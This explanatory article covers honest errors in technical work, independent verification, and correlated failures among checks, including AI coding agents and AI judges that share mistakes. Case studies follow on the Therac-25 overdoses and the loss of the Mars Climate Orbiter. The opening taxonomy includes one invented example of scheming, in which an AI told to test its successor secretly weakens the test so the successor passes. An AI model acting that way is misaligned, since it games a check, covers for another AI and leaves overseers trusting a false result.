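# Catastrophes caused by honest errors in unverified technical work, and what they suggest about AI

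## Honest errors and the checks meant to catch them

An honest error is a mistake in work that its maker believed was correct. Engineers, programmers, analysts and scientists make them constantly, and colleagues, tests or later users usually catch them before they do much damage. Some well-known failures began with mistakes that nobody caught in time: the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine, the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, the spreadsheet error in Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's paper on public debt, the replication crisis in psychology and other sciences, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS.

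Can technical work cause serious harm even when everyone involved believes it is right? Does AI make such harm more likely, now that it writes software, analyses data and drafts research faster than people can read the results?

### Honest, careless and dishonest

Honesty in this sense concerns what the maker believed. It leaves open how careful the maker was, so an honest error can also be a careless one. Some invented examples mark the boundaries:

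- Honest error: an engineer uses a formula that fails at low temperatures and thinks it holds there.
- Negligence: an engineer skips a test that the company's procedure requires, because the deadline is tomorrow.
- Concealment: a manager learns that a part failed its test and leaves the failure out of the report to the regulator.
- Fraud: a scientist makes up data for patients who never existed.
- Scheming: an AI system, told to test its successor, secretly weakens the test so that the successor will pass.

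*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines scheming as an AI covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and says a catastrophe could happen without it.

Real cases often mix honest error with negligence or concealment. An engineer who skipped a test may sincerely believe that the part is fine. Concealment often starts with an honest error that somebody discovers and keeps quiet about, and their silence becomes a second cause of the harm.

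Whether an error was honest depends on what the researcher believed, which outsiders can only infer. US rules on research misconduct cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism and exclude honest error. According to the National Law Review, the proposed rule defined honest error as "a mistake made in good faith", but the final rule omits that definition. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) instead lists what institutions should consider: whether the researcher followed the accepted practices of the field, whether the error is a single occurrence or part of a pattern, whether a competent person could plausibly have made it, and, if there are many errors, whether most of them push the data towards the hypothesis.

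That last test is useful but can mislead. People tend to look harder at results they dislike, so honest errors that support a hypothesis probably go uncaught more often than those that undermine it. A one-sided set of mistakes is some evidence of fraud, but honest but uneven checking would also produce one.

A disaster that depended on somebody hiding a known fault is mostly a warning about concealment, and an AI system with no wish to hide anything might not repeat it. But if people would have been harmed even if everyone had told the truth as they saw it, good intentions are not enough protection.

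### Verification, validation and independent review

Engineers divide checking into verification and validation. Verification checks that work meets its specification, the written statement of what it has to do. Validation checks that the specification and the work suit the real purpose. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* gives the question for verification as "Are we building the product right?" and the question for validation as "Are we building the right product?"

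Engineers verify a product by comparing it with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validate it by checking whether it does its job in the conditions where people will use it. NASA lists test, analysis, inspection and demonstration as methods for both. A pump that delivers drugs to hospital patients passes verification if it delivers exactly the doses in its specification. If the specification's author had adults in mind and the hospital puts the pump in a children's ward, verification won't reveal the problem, but validation might.

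People are poorly placed to check their own work because they already believe it is right. This is the reason for independent review, which software engineers call independent verification and validation (IV&V). The usual definition requires three kinds of independence. Reviewers are technically independent if they form their own view of the problem, managerially independent if they do not answer to the project's managers, and financially independent if the project does not control their budget. According to a National Academies report, independence is the most misunderstood feature of such reviews, and tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut review when large software changes call for more of it.

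Managerial and financial independence protect reviewers from pressure, but they don't help a reviewer who learned the same wrong thing as the author. Technical independence comes closer to solving this problem, but a reviewer who forms a separate view can still make the same mistake.

An escape occurs when an error gets past every check and into use. Work is unverified if people rely on it before anyone has run a check that could have exposed the error. A program can pass a thousand tests and still be unverified if its fault could not have made any of them fail.

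### Five questions about an escape

NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) quotes Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who said after the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter: "The problem here was not the error." In his account, the problem was that nobody had looked at the work from end to end and found the error. Any large project will contain mistakes, so most of the questions worth asking about a failure are about the checks.

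The Hubble Space Telescope makes a short trial case. NASA launched it in 1990 with a main mirror of slightly the wrong shape.

1. What was the error? Rodney, in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, places it in the assembly of the reflective null corrector, an optical instrument for testing the shape of the mirror. The makers shaped the mirror to agree with a faulty instrument.
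2. What check would have shown it? Any good measurement that did not depend on that instrument.
3. What did the existing checks assume? That the null corrector was right.
4. What warnings came, and how did people explain them away? Data revealing the flaw turned up from time to time during manufacture. Senior staff at the manufacturer put them down to a faulty piece of test equipment, according to the investigating committee, whose report the Los Angeles Times (1990) covered.
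5. How did the error come to light, and after how much harm? Both of the telescope's imaging cameras showed the same distortion, and NASA announced the flaw two months after launch, as NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw* recounts. Nobody was hurt, but the flaw threatened up to half of the planned experiments and observations.

On this account, the assembly mistake looks honest, but the people in charge seem to have handled the warnings carelessly. The error in Hubble's mirror got past the checks, though the mirror was not strictly unverified work. Somebody had made measurements that exposed the error, but the people in charge trusted the faulty instrument instead.

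### What three checks let through

Suppose a piece of work goes through three checks before it is used, and each check misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, so that an error missed by one check is no more or less likely to be missed by the next, then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, of errors escape all three.

Now suppose that each check still misses 20% of errors, but 15% of all errors are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because they rest on the same wrong assumption. Each check then also misses 5 of the remaining 85 percentage points, or about 5.9% of the visible errors. If those misses are independent, all three checks together miss only about one in 5,000 of the visible errors. The total share that escapes is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0002, or almost exactly 15%, which is nearly nineteen times the share that escapes independent checks.

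| Number of checks | Errors that escape, independent misses | Errors that escape, 15% invisible to every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 15.0% |

Each added check cuts the number of undetected errors by a factor of five if the checks miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, the second check helps somewhat and the rest add almost nothing.

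The people running the checks are also likely to underestimate the problem, because they know only about errors that at least one check caught. With the blind spot, each check catches 80 of every 85 known errors, so it seems to miss about 6%. Someone who assumed the checks were independent would estimate that 0.02% of errors escape, when in fact 15% do. Truly independent checks would seem to miss about 19% each, so their records would look worse than those of the checks with the shared blind spot.

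A long list of reviews, tests and approvals is weak evidence that work is sound, because the checks may share an assumption with the work and with each other. If they do, the length of the list hardly matters. AI systems could supply many extra reviewers at low cost, but their value depends on whether they miss different errors.

### How often people and programs make the same mistake

The 15% is invented, but in the 1980s software engineers tested how often real errors coincide. They were interested in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently.

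Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out common faults. All the versions were then run on the same million inputs. Of the 27, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

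About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles when the task was to compare the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results at a computer's limited precision.

Knight and Leveson offered several explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or compilers and tests may remove individual slips and leave behind the misconceptions that many people share. If the second explanation is right, checking makes the surviving errors more alike, and the next reviewer is likely to miss the same errors that a thorough review missed. They cautioned that they had studied one small program and that the result might not apply to others.

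Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a given circle, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by models from different vendors.

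Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. About 68% of the trios never failed at all, while the others failed on roughly 416 inputs each (a figure that follows from the published totals), and the worst failed on 419. Voting prevented failures from one-off faults, including those of one very bad program, but almost none of the failures from the shared fault.

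AI systems that grade other systems' work also tend to make errors on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten AI judges to pick the better of two answers. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. By a standard formula, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, or about 3.5 for these ten. Three stronger models from three different companies were right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

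Some of that overlap may come from errors in the benchmarks. When a reference answer is wrong, good judges will all be marked wrong together, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels could distort their estimate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. It lists shared training and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data cannot separate them. It is also unclear how much using models from different developers reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about as much between companies as within one.

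In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. Joint failures would be too rare to show up in any practical amount of testing but still too frequent to accept. Anyone who wants to rely on several checks for such software has to justify treating them as independent by how they were made: who wrote them, from which specification, and with what assumptions.

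## 1985 to 1987: the Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Earlier models had safety hardware that could stop a dangerous beam independently of the computer. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. No official body fully investigated the accidents. Most of the evidence comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could not obtain AECL's own records of how it developed the software.

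### Two beams from one machine

The machine accelerated electrons and used them in two ways. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the narrow electron beam over a wider area before it entered the patient. For deeper tumours, the machine fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened out the dose. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as the one used in electron mode.

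A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. It also had a third position, where a mirror and an ordinary light helped the operator line up the patient and the beam was never supposed to come on. If the strong current used for X-rays came on while the turntable was in any position other than the one for X-rays, the target and filter were not there to absorb it, and a concentrated electron beam reached the patient.

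A typical treatment was about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. The overdoses were far larger, though over small areas. Leveson and Turner's dose estimates are uncertain because the machines behaved differently when hospitals later simulated the faults.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
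| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but much less than in the second Yakima accident | Chronic ulcer and dead tissue, which needed surgery; minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000, from AECL's simulation | Brain injury; died after three weeks |
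| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

### Wrong explanations

The patient in Marietta told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. The hospital had no printed record of the treatment because the printout feature was off.

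Seven weeks later in Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed the message "H-tilt" and a reading of no dose. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, which was standard practice, and the machine stopped again. After the fifth pause it shut down fully, and a technician found nothing wrong with it.

AECL could not reproduce the malfunction either. It suspected one of the three small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers found a weakness in the design that allowed an error in one switch signal to leave the position ambiguous. They fixed this and told hospitals that the new design was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But in its final report on the incident to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL said it could not be firm about the cause.

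A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau also asked for one, and it wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment so that operators could not press "P" to continue. AECL did not install the device at the time, and it responded to the second request by reducing the permitted retries from five to three.

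The machine in Yakima already had the new switch design when a patient there developed a striped red mark on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad as a possible cause, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL wrote that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the damage, and gave two pages of technical reasons. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had ruled out the machine because of the claimed improvement in safety. The repair in Hamilton had probably addressed the wrong cause, and it made the next overdose harder to recognise.

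At the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients had X-ray treatment. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready". When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units, out of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed.

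The patient was alone in a shielded room, where the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him.

AECL's engineers tested the Therac-25 for a day without reproducing the malfunction. One of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and the same message appeared.

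### The fault that depended on fast typing

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and tried to reproduce the message with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. According to *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), they spent hours at the console that Friday evening, re-entering the prescription. They eventually found that the malfunction appeared when the operator made the correction quickly. She had entered so many prescriptions that she could do it within a few seconds. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error, Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

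Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault from AECL's description to the FDA:

1. The operator enters "x" and moves the cursor to the bottom line of the screen. The program marks data entry as complete.
2. The data-entry routine looks up the beam settings for X-ray mode and starts to set several magnets that bend the beam, which takes about eight seconds.
3. During this wait the program checks for edits, but only while a particular flag is on. It turns the flag off after the first part of the wait and misses any later edit.
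4. The operator moves up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom line before the eight seconds are over. The screen now shows the correct mode.
5. A separate routine reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
6. The data-entry routine finishes with the magnets. Data entry is still marked as complete, so the program goes ahead with the X-ray settings.

The machine then delivered a beam set for X-rays while the turntable was in position for electrons. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which simultaneous activities finish. The program apparently did not check that the beam settings matched the turntable's position.

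This part of the code had two mistakes. It turned off the flag too early, and its "complete" mark recorded only that the cursor had once reached the bottom line, even if the cursor had since moved away. AECL corrected both.

### The counter that returned to zero

The last accident, in Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. The operator checked the patient's alignment with the turntable in the mirror position, then gave the "set" command to move it into position for X-ray treatment. The patient should have received 86 rads in total, including two small exposures for film.

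While the machine was being set up, a routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a variable called Class3. A second routine read Class3 and checked the turntable only if the value was not zero.

Class3 was stored in one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 brought it back to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command during one of those passes. The turntable was still in the mirror position, and the machine turned on the full beam with no target and nothing to spread the electrons.

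Class3 only had to be nonzero, so the program did not need to count anything. AECL corrected the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

AECL took about a week to look beyond the hardware. One useful clue was a film that the operator had forgotten under the patient. It appeared to match another film that the hospital's physicist later exposed with the turntable in the mirror position.

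AECL had been preparing other safety changes since the Tyler accidents nine months earlier but had not yet installed them. According to an FDA report, AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes would have prevented this overdose.

Nobody knows for certain which faults caused the first three accidents. An FDA official thought the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose too. Rose treats this as established and attributes the first Yakima overdose to the same fault, but Leveson and Turner found no way to determine the cause of either overdose.

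### Why the checks missed both faults

One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, building on the Therac-6 program, which dated from 1972, and reusing routines from the Therac-20. AECL had developed both earlier machines with a French company, CGR, by adding a computer to older designs that could work without one. Both machines kept the hardware interlocks of those designs, which stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state. The Therac-25 replaced many of these interlocks with software checks.

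The Therac-20 also had the editing fault. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 used for teaching blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students arrived, then ran normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger discovered that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings were triggering the fault. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt.

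This made the old software's record misleading. The code looked sound after years without an injury, partly because the interlocks had worked. AECL kept the code for the Therac-25 but removed many of the interlocks.

Testing was unlikely to find either fault, because a tester would have needed to edit the prescription within eight seconds to trigger one, or press a button during one particular pass of a loop to trigger the other. AECL mostly tested the complete machine and did little separate testing of the software. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL took this reliability as proof of safety.

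AECL's formal safety analysis, in March 1983, was a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it and assigns them probabilities. The tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, that the computer would select the wrong energy, and 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million, that it would select the wrong mode. AECL did not justify either number in its report.

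The figures were so small because the analysis excluded any programming errors that remained after testing. It assumed that the computer could go wrong only through faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise. But the faults that caused the overdoses were in the code all along, and the right keystrokes at the right moment would trigger them even when the hardware was working properly.

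No realistic amount of testing could have supported them anyway. Even if AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours without a failure, that would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 900 hours.

The operators could not be expected to catch what the analysis had missed. Error messages often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant the dose had been either too high or too low. At one clinic, the machine showed 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator in one of the accidents said she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

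When an unspread, high-current beam caused an overdose, it also overwhelmed the chambers that measured the radiation, so they gave a low reading. The operator in Tyler saw a correct prescription, a "verified" message and a dose that seemed too small, so it was reasonable for her to press "P".

### Were these honest errors?

Leveson and Turner report no evidence that the programmer knew of either fault. He left AECL in 1986, and the lawyers who wanted to question him never did, so any judgement about what he believed must rest on the code. Both faults look like ordinary mistakes that benefited nobody, so they were probably honest errors. But AECL was careless to rely on one person's poorly documented code with so little testing.

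AECL's repeated statements that the machine could not overdose anyone may also have been sincere. Its engineers had tried and failed to reproduce the accidents, and they trusted their risk figures. Its statements about earlier accidents are harder to defend. In February 1986 it told the hospital in Yakima that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". A month later, according to Hager, AECL staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him that the company knew of no overexposures.

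By then AECL had investigated the injury in Hamilton and recalled the machine because of it. The patient in Marietta had also sued. Still said AECL received official notice of the suit in November 1985, but AECL said it was March 1986. Leveson and Turner call the reply to Hager odd.

The letter to Yakima may have meant only that nobody else had a striped burn, as Rose suggests. The Online Ethics Center found no evidence that anyone at AECL told the people who answered later hospitals about the lawsuit. Neither of these possible excuses explains what Hager says he heard, because the company had told regulators and users about a problem in Hamilton months before, though users complained that it had not told them a patient was injured.

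Still told Rose that AECL had telephoned to warn him that talking about the first accident was libel unless he had proof. An unnamed source at the hospital in Tyler told her that AECL's representatives knew the machine could hurt people when they denied it. Both people had reason to be angry with the company, and one is anonymous, so their recollections do not prove that AECL lied. But it seems likely that at least some of its staff withheld information they should have shared.

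If AECL had been honest about the earlier cases, the staff in Yakima and Tyler would have had good reason to suspect the machine, and the patients in Tyler might have been saved. Honesty would not have helped the first two patients, because when they were injured AECL had little to disclose except one physicist's odd question. Even when its engineers looked for a fault in Hamilton, they did not find it.

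### The regulators' response

AECL could sell the Therac-25 without independent FDA approval because it only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. Hospitals had no legal duty to report accidents before Congress changed the law in 1990, and the FDA apparently did not hear about the Marietta overdose until after those in Tyler.

On 15 April 1986, AECL sent users a letter telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape the switch so that nobody could use it for editing. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. In May the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. When the FDA asked for a test plan, AECL replied that no single plan existed because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years".

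Hospitals kept treating patients with the machine until after the sixth overdose. In February 1987, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise users to stop routine treatments, and the advice stayed in force until August. One FDA director wrote that the proposed repairs would probably correct the known faults, but that he was not convinced there were no others.

The physicists who used the machines pushed for many of the changes that followed. The final plan, in July 1987, included a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. It also added the independent turntable sensor that the consultant in Hamilton had recommended almost two years earlier. Any interruption related to the dose would end the treatment, and operators would get error messages they could understand.

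Checking was still unreliable at this late stage. An FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test data seemed to show the repair for the editing fault did not work. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

An outside consultant also inspected the code and found no faulty path in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy selection. But the code was so complex that the inspection gave little confidence in them. AECL therefore added hardware interlocks for both functions. Ed Miller of the FDA would not say that all the dangerous software faults were gone, but he was confident that the machine's new safety features would prevent a catastrophe if one remained.

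### Thirty years later

Nancy Leveson returned to the case in *The Therac-25* (2017), an article for the magazine that had published the original investigation. She reported that similar radiation overdoses were still happening and that engineers in many industries were still replacing hardware protection with software. She thought the FDA's response had been impressive once it understood the accidents, but that its later follow-through was weak.

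She also points out that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. She argues that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements, yet most safety standards focus on whether the code meets its requirements. Better verification might have caught the two Therac-25 faults, but on her account it would do little to prevent most other software accidents.

Her strongest criticism is of numerical risk assessments. She says that in every software accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used one to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. She doesn't list the cases, so readers cannot easily check this, but AECL's figures fit the pattern.

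As an alternative she describes SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bars predicted probabilities from safety decisions and accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. The Navy lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme covered. But the ban on predictions is only one part of SUBSAFE, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it.

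## 1999: the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter project had a correct written requirement, but one program on the ground did not meet it. The loss of the orbiter therefore does not fit Leveson's point that most software accidents come from flawed requirements.

The orbiter left Earth on 11 December 1998 to study the weather on Mars and to relay signals from a second spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed and navigated the mission. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver had built the orbiter and operated it from day to day. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit, passed behind Mars and never made contact again.

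A NASA board investigated the loss and wrote two reports. *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (NASA, 1999) covers the accident, and the second report (NASA, 2000) covers how the agency managed its projects. The board's members all worked for NASA and one of its consultants was a Lockheed Martin vice-president, but neither report reads like a defence of either organisation.

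### Why small thruster firings mattered

The orbiter held its orientation with reaction wheels, which are flywheels that turn a spacecraft one way by spinning the other way. Its single solar panel stuck out on one side, so the pressure of sunlight kept twisting the spacecraft. The wheels spun faster to resist the twist. Whenever they neared their top speed, small thrusters fired so that the wheels could slow down.

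Because of where they were mounted, the thrusters also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, as the space writer James Oberg explains in The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories*. The pushes were too weak for the onboard accelerometers to detect, but their effect grew with time. If gravity and later corrections are ignored, a stray sideways speed of one centimetre per second moves a spacecraft about 250 km in nine and a half months. The orbiter was meant to make its first pass over Mars at an altitude of 226 km.

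The navigators therefore had to account for every firing, and there were 10 to 14 times as many as they expected. They had assumed that the orbiter would behave like the Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical panels. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter 180 degrees every day to cancel out the twisting. They later decided the flip was unnecessary and dropped it, but the navigators never heard about the change.

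### Pounds read as newtons

Information about each firing reached the navigators in four steps:

1. The thrusters fired, and the orbiter sent data about the firing to Earth.
2. A ground program called SM_FORCES, short for "small forces", used the firing time and the thrusters' rated performance to work out the impulse, which is force multiplied by time.
3. The program wrote the impulse to an output file.
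4. JPL's navigation software read the file, calculated the change in the orbiter's velocity and added it to the trajectory model.

The navigation software expected newton-seconds, the metric unit of impulse, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons.

If a firing had an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, the file contained the number 10, and the navigation software read it as 10 newton-seconds. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch, so the firing would change its velocity by about 7.1 cm per second, but the model would show a change of only 1.6 cm per second. The model included only 22% of each push. Random errors would have partly cancelled out over many firings, but this error always understated the push by the same factor.

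The orbiter's own computer made the same calculation in metric units and got it right.

### The specification nobody checked

The interface specification for this file, which set the format and units of data passed between teams, required newton-seconds. Noel Hinners, a Lockheed Martin vice-president, said the company's engineers had forgotten to check it. "To be very blunt, it was overlooked," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault*.

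The testers did not use the specification properly either. NASA's board found no sign that anyone had tested the program end to end, from thruster data to navigation, and it could not tell whether independent reviewers had verified the ground software. The project had not listed the program as critical to the mission, a label that would have brought it closer review. Some tests of the program and the navigation calculations did take place, but they missed the error.

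NASA's second report calls the development team's inexperience a key factor. Some new members had too little training, and the team lacked experienced specialists to guide them.

SM_FORCES was therefore unverified work, despite the tests, because apparently none of them compared the units in the file with those in the specification. The error also looks honest, since nobody stood to gain from it and neither of the board's reports suggests that anyone knew about it before the loss. But it was careless, because the correct unit was in a document that the programmers were supposed to follow.

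### Five months of unexplained discrepancies

For the first four months of the flight, the files had formatting errors and wrong data about the orbiter's orientation, so the navigators could not use them. Instead, Lockheed Martin emailed the navigators when a firing was taking place, and the navigators estimated its effect themselves. They started using corrected files in April 1999, and within a week it was clear that the data understated the effect of the firings.

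The size of the error was much harder to see, because the navigators measured the orbiter's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only movement towards or away from Earth. Most of the push from the thrusters was at right angles to the line between Earth and the orbiter. It was also at right angles to the orbiter's path, and it brought the path closer to Mars.

As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators calculated its course from Doppler data, from distance measurements, and from both together. The calculations from Doppler data alone consistently put the orbiter closer to the planet than the others did, and the team never resolved the disagreement.

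The navigators had a better check available in the orbiter's own figures for the velocity changes. The orbiter was regularly sending these back in the right units, but the navigators did not find this out until long after launch. According to NASA's board, comparing those figures early with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

JPL had a formal procedure for reporting problems, called "Incident, Surprise, Anomaly", but nobody used it for the trouble with the firings. The navigators relied on email, and some of the team did not know what the procedure was for. A formal report would have stayed open until someone resolved it, but people could read an email about a small discrepancy and move on, especially after months of similar discrepancies with no visible harm. The operations project also had no systems engineer or mission assurance manager, whose jobs would have included following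 up such problems, and people hesitated when the board asked who the mission manager was.

The navigators were not in a strong position to insist. They had joined shortly before launch and had not attended the main design reviews. In the period before arrival, one navigator and the team's leader handled the orbiter, while the operations project was also running two other Mars missions.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the silence. The board wrote that the navigators did not communicate their concerns effectively. Oberg (2000), in *Houston, we have a problem*, puts more blame on the managers. He says they assumed all was well unless someone could prove otherwise, and later faulted the navigators for not documenting their worries. He does not name his sources for this. The navigators' version is largely missing from the public record, partly because JPL did not let the orbiter team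 answer reporters' questions about the board's conclusions. The board and Oberg may both be right, since busy managers can easily put off a team that struggles to explain its concern.

### The last course correction

On 15 September the orbiter made its fourth and last scheduled course correction. Estimates of its minimum distance from Mars then fell steadily.

| Time of estimate | Altitude at closest approach |
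|---|---|
| Plan for the fourth correction | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150 to 170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The orbiter could survive a pass at 80 km but probably no lower.

The flight plan allowed for an optional fifth course correction, which could have raised the orbiter to a safer altitude. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed a request to make it. The Los Angeles Times reported that the request came from the navigators and that others turned it down.

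NASA's board gives several reasons why a fifth course correction was not made. Nobody had finished the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and there were no agreed criteria for deciding whether to make it. The spacecraft's onboard schedule for entering orbit took priority and left no time to send the commands for another correction, carry it out and check the result. A change of orbit could also have delayed the orbiter's use as a relay for the lander. The people involved did not fully understand how much depended on the decision.

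Every estimate was still above the 80 km thought necessary for the orbiter to survive, so the navigators could believe that it would. But the estimate had dropped by as much as 116 km in about a week and nobody knew why, which was a good reason to distrust the remaining 30 km margin.

The orbiter's signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted as the spacecraft passed behind Mars. The orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it into an orbit around the Sun.

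Four days later, the navigators met the spacecraft engineers to discuss the discrepancies in the velocity data. Two days after that, the teams found the factor of 4.45. They might have found it just as quickly in April, but before the loss they had less reason to set aside other work to look for it.

### Root cause and missed checks

NASA's board named one root cause, the failure to use metric units in the ground software, and eight contributing causes:

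- Nobody detected that the model of the orbiter's velocity changes was wrong.
- The navigators did not know the spacecraft well.
- The team did not make the fifth course correction.
- Systems engineers did not properly manage the transition from development to operations.
- The different parts of the project communicated poorly.
- The navigation team had too few people.
- Staff had too little training.
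- Verification and validation did not adequately cover the ground software.

NASA's draft rules defined a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain of events that a procedure, or a person following one, could have controlled. The first such mistake need not be the most important, so the board could name the wrong units as the root cause and still think the failure to catch them mattered more.

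NASA officials took that view from the start. In the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, NASA's Carl Pilcher says that people make mistakes all the time and that the systems for catching them had failed. The first press coverage therefore does not support Oberg, who accuses the agency of dishonestly blaming low-level engineers straight after the loss. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) reaches the same conclusion as Pilcher and describes errors in complex space systems as inevitable.

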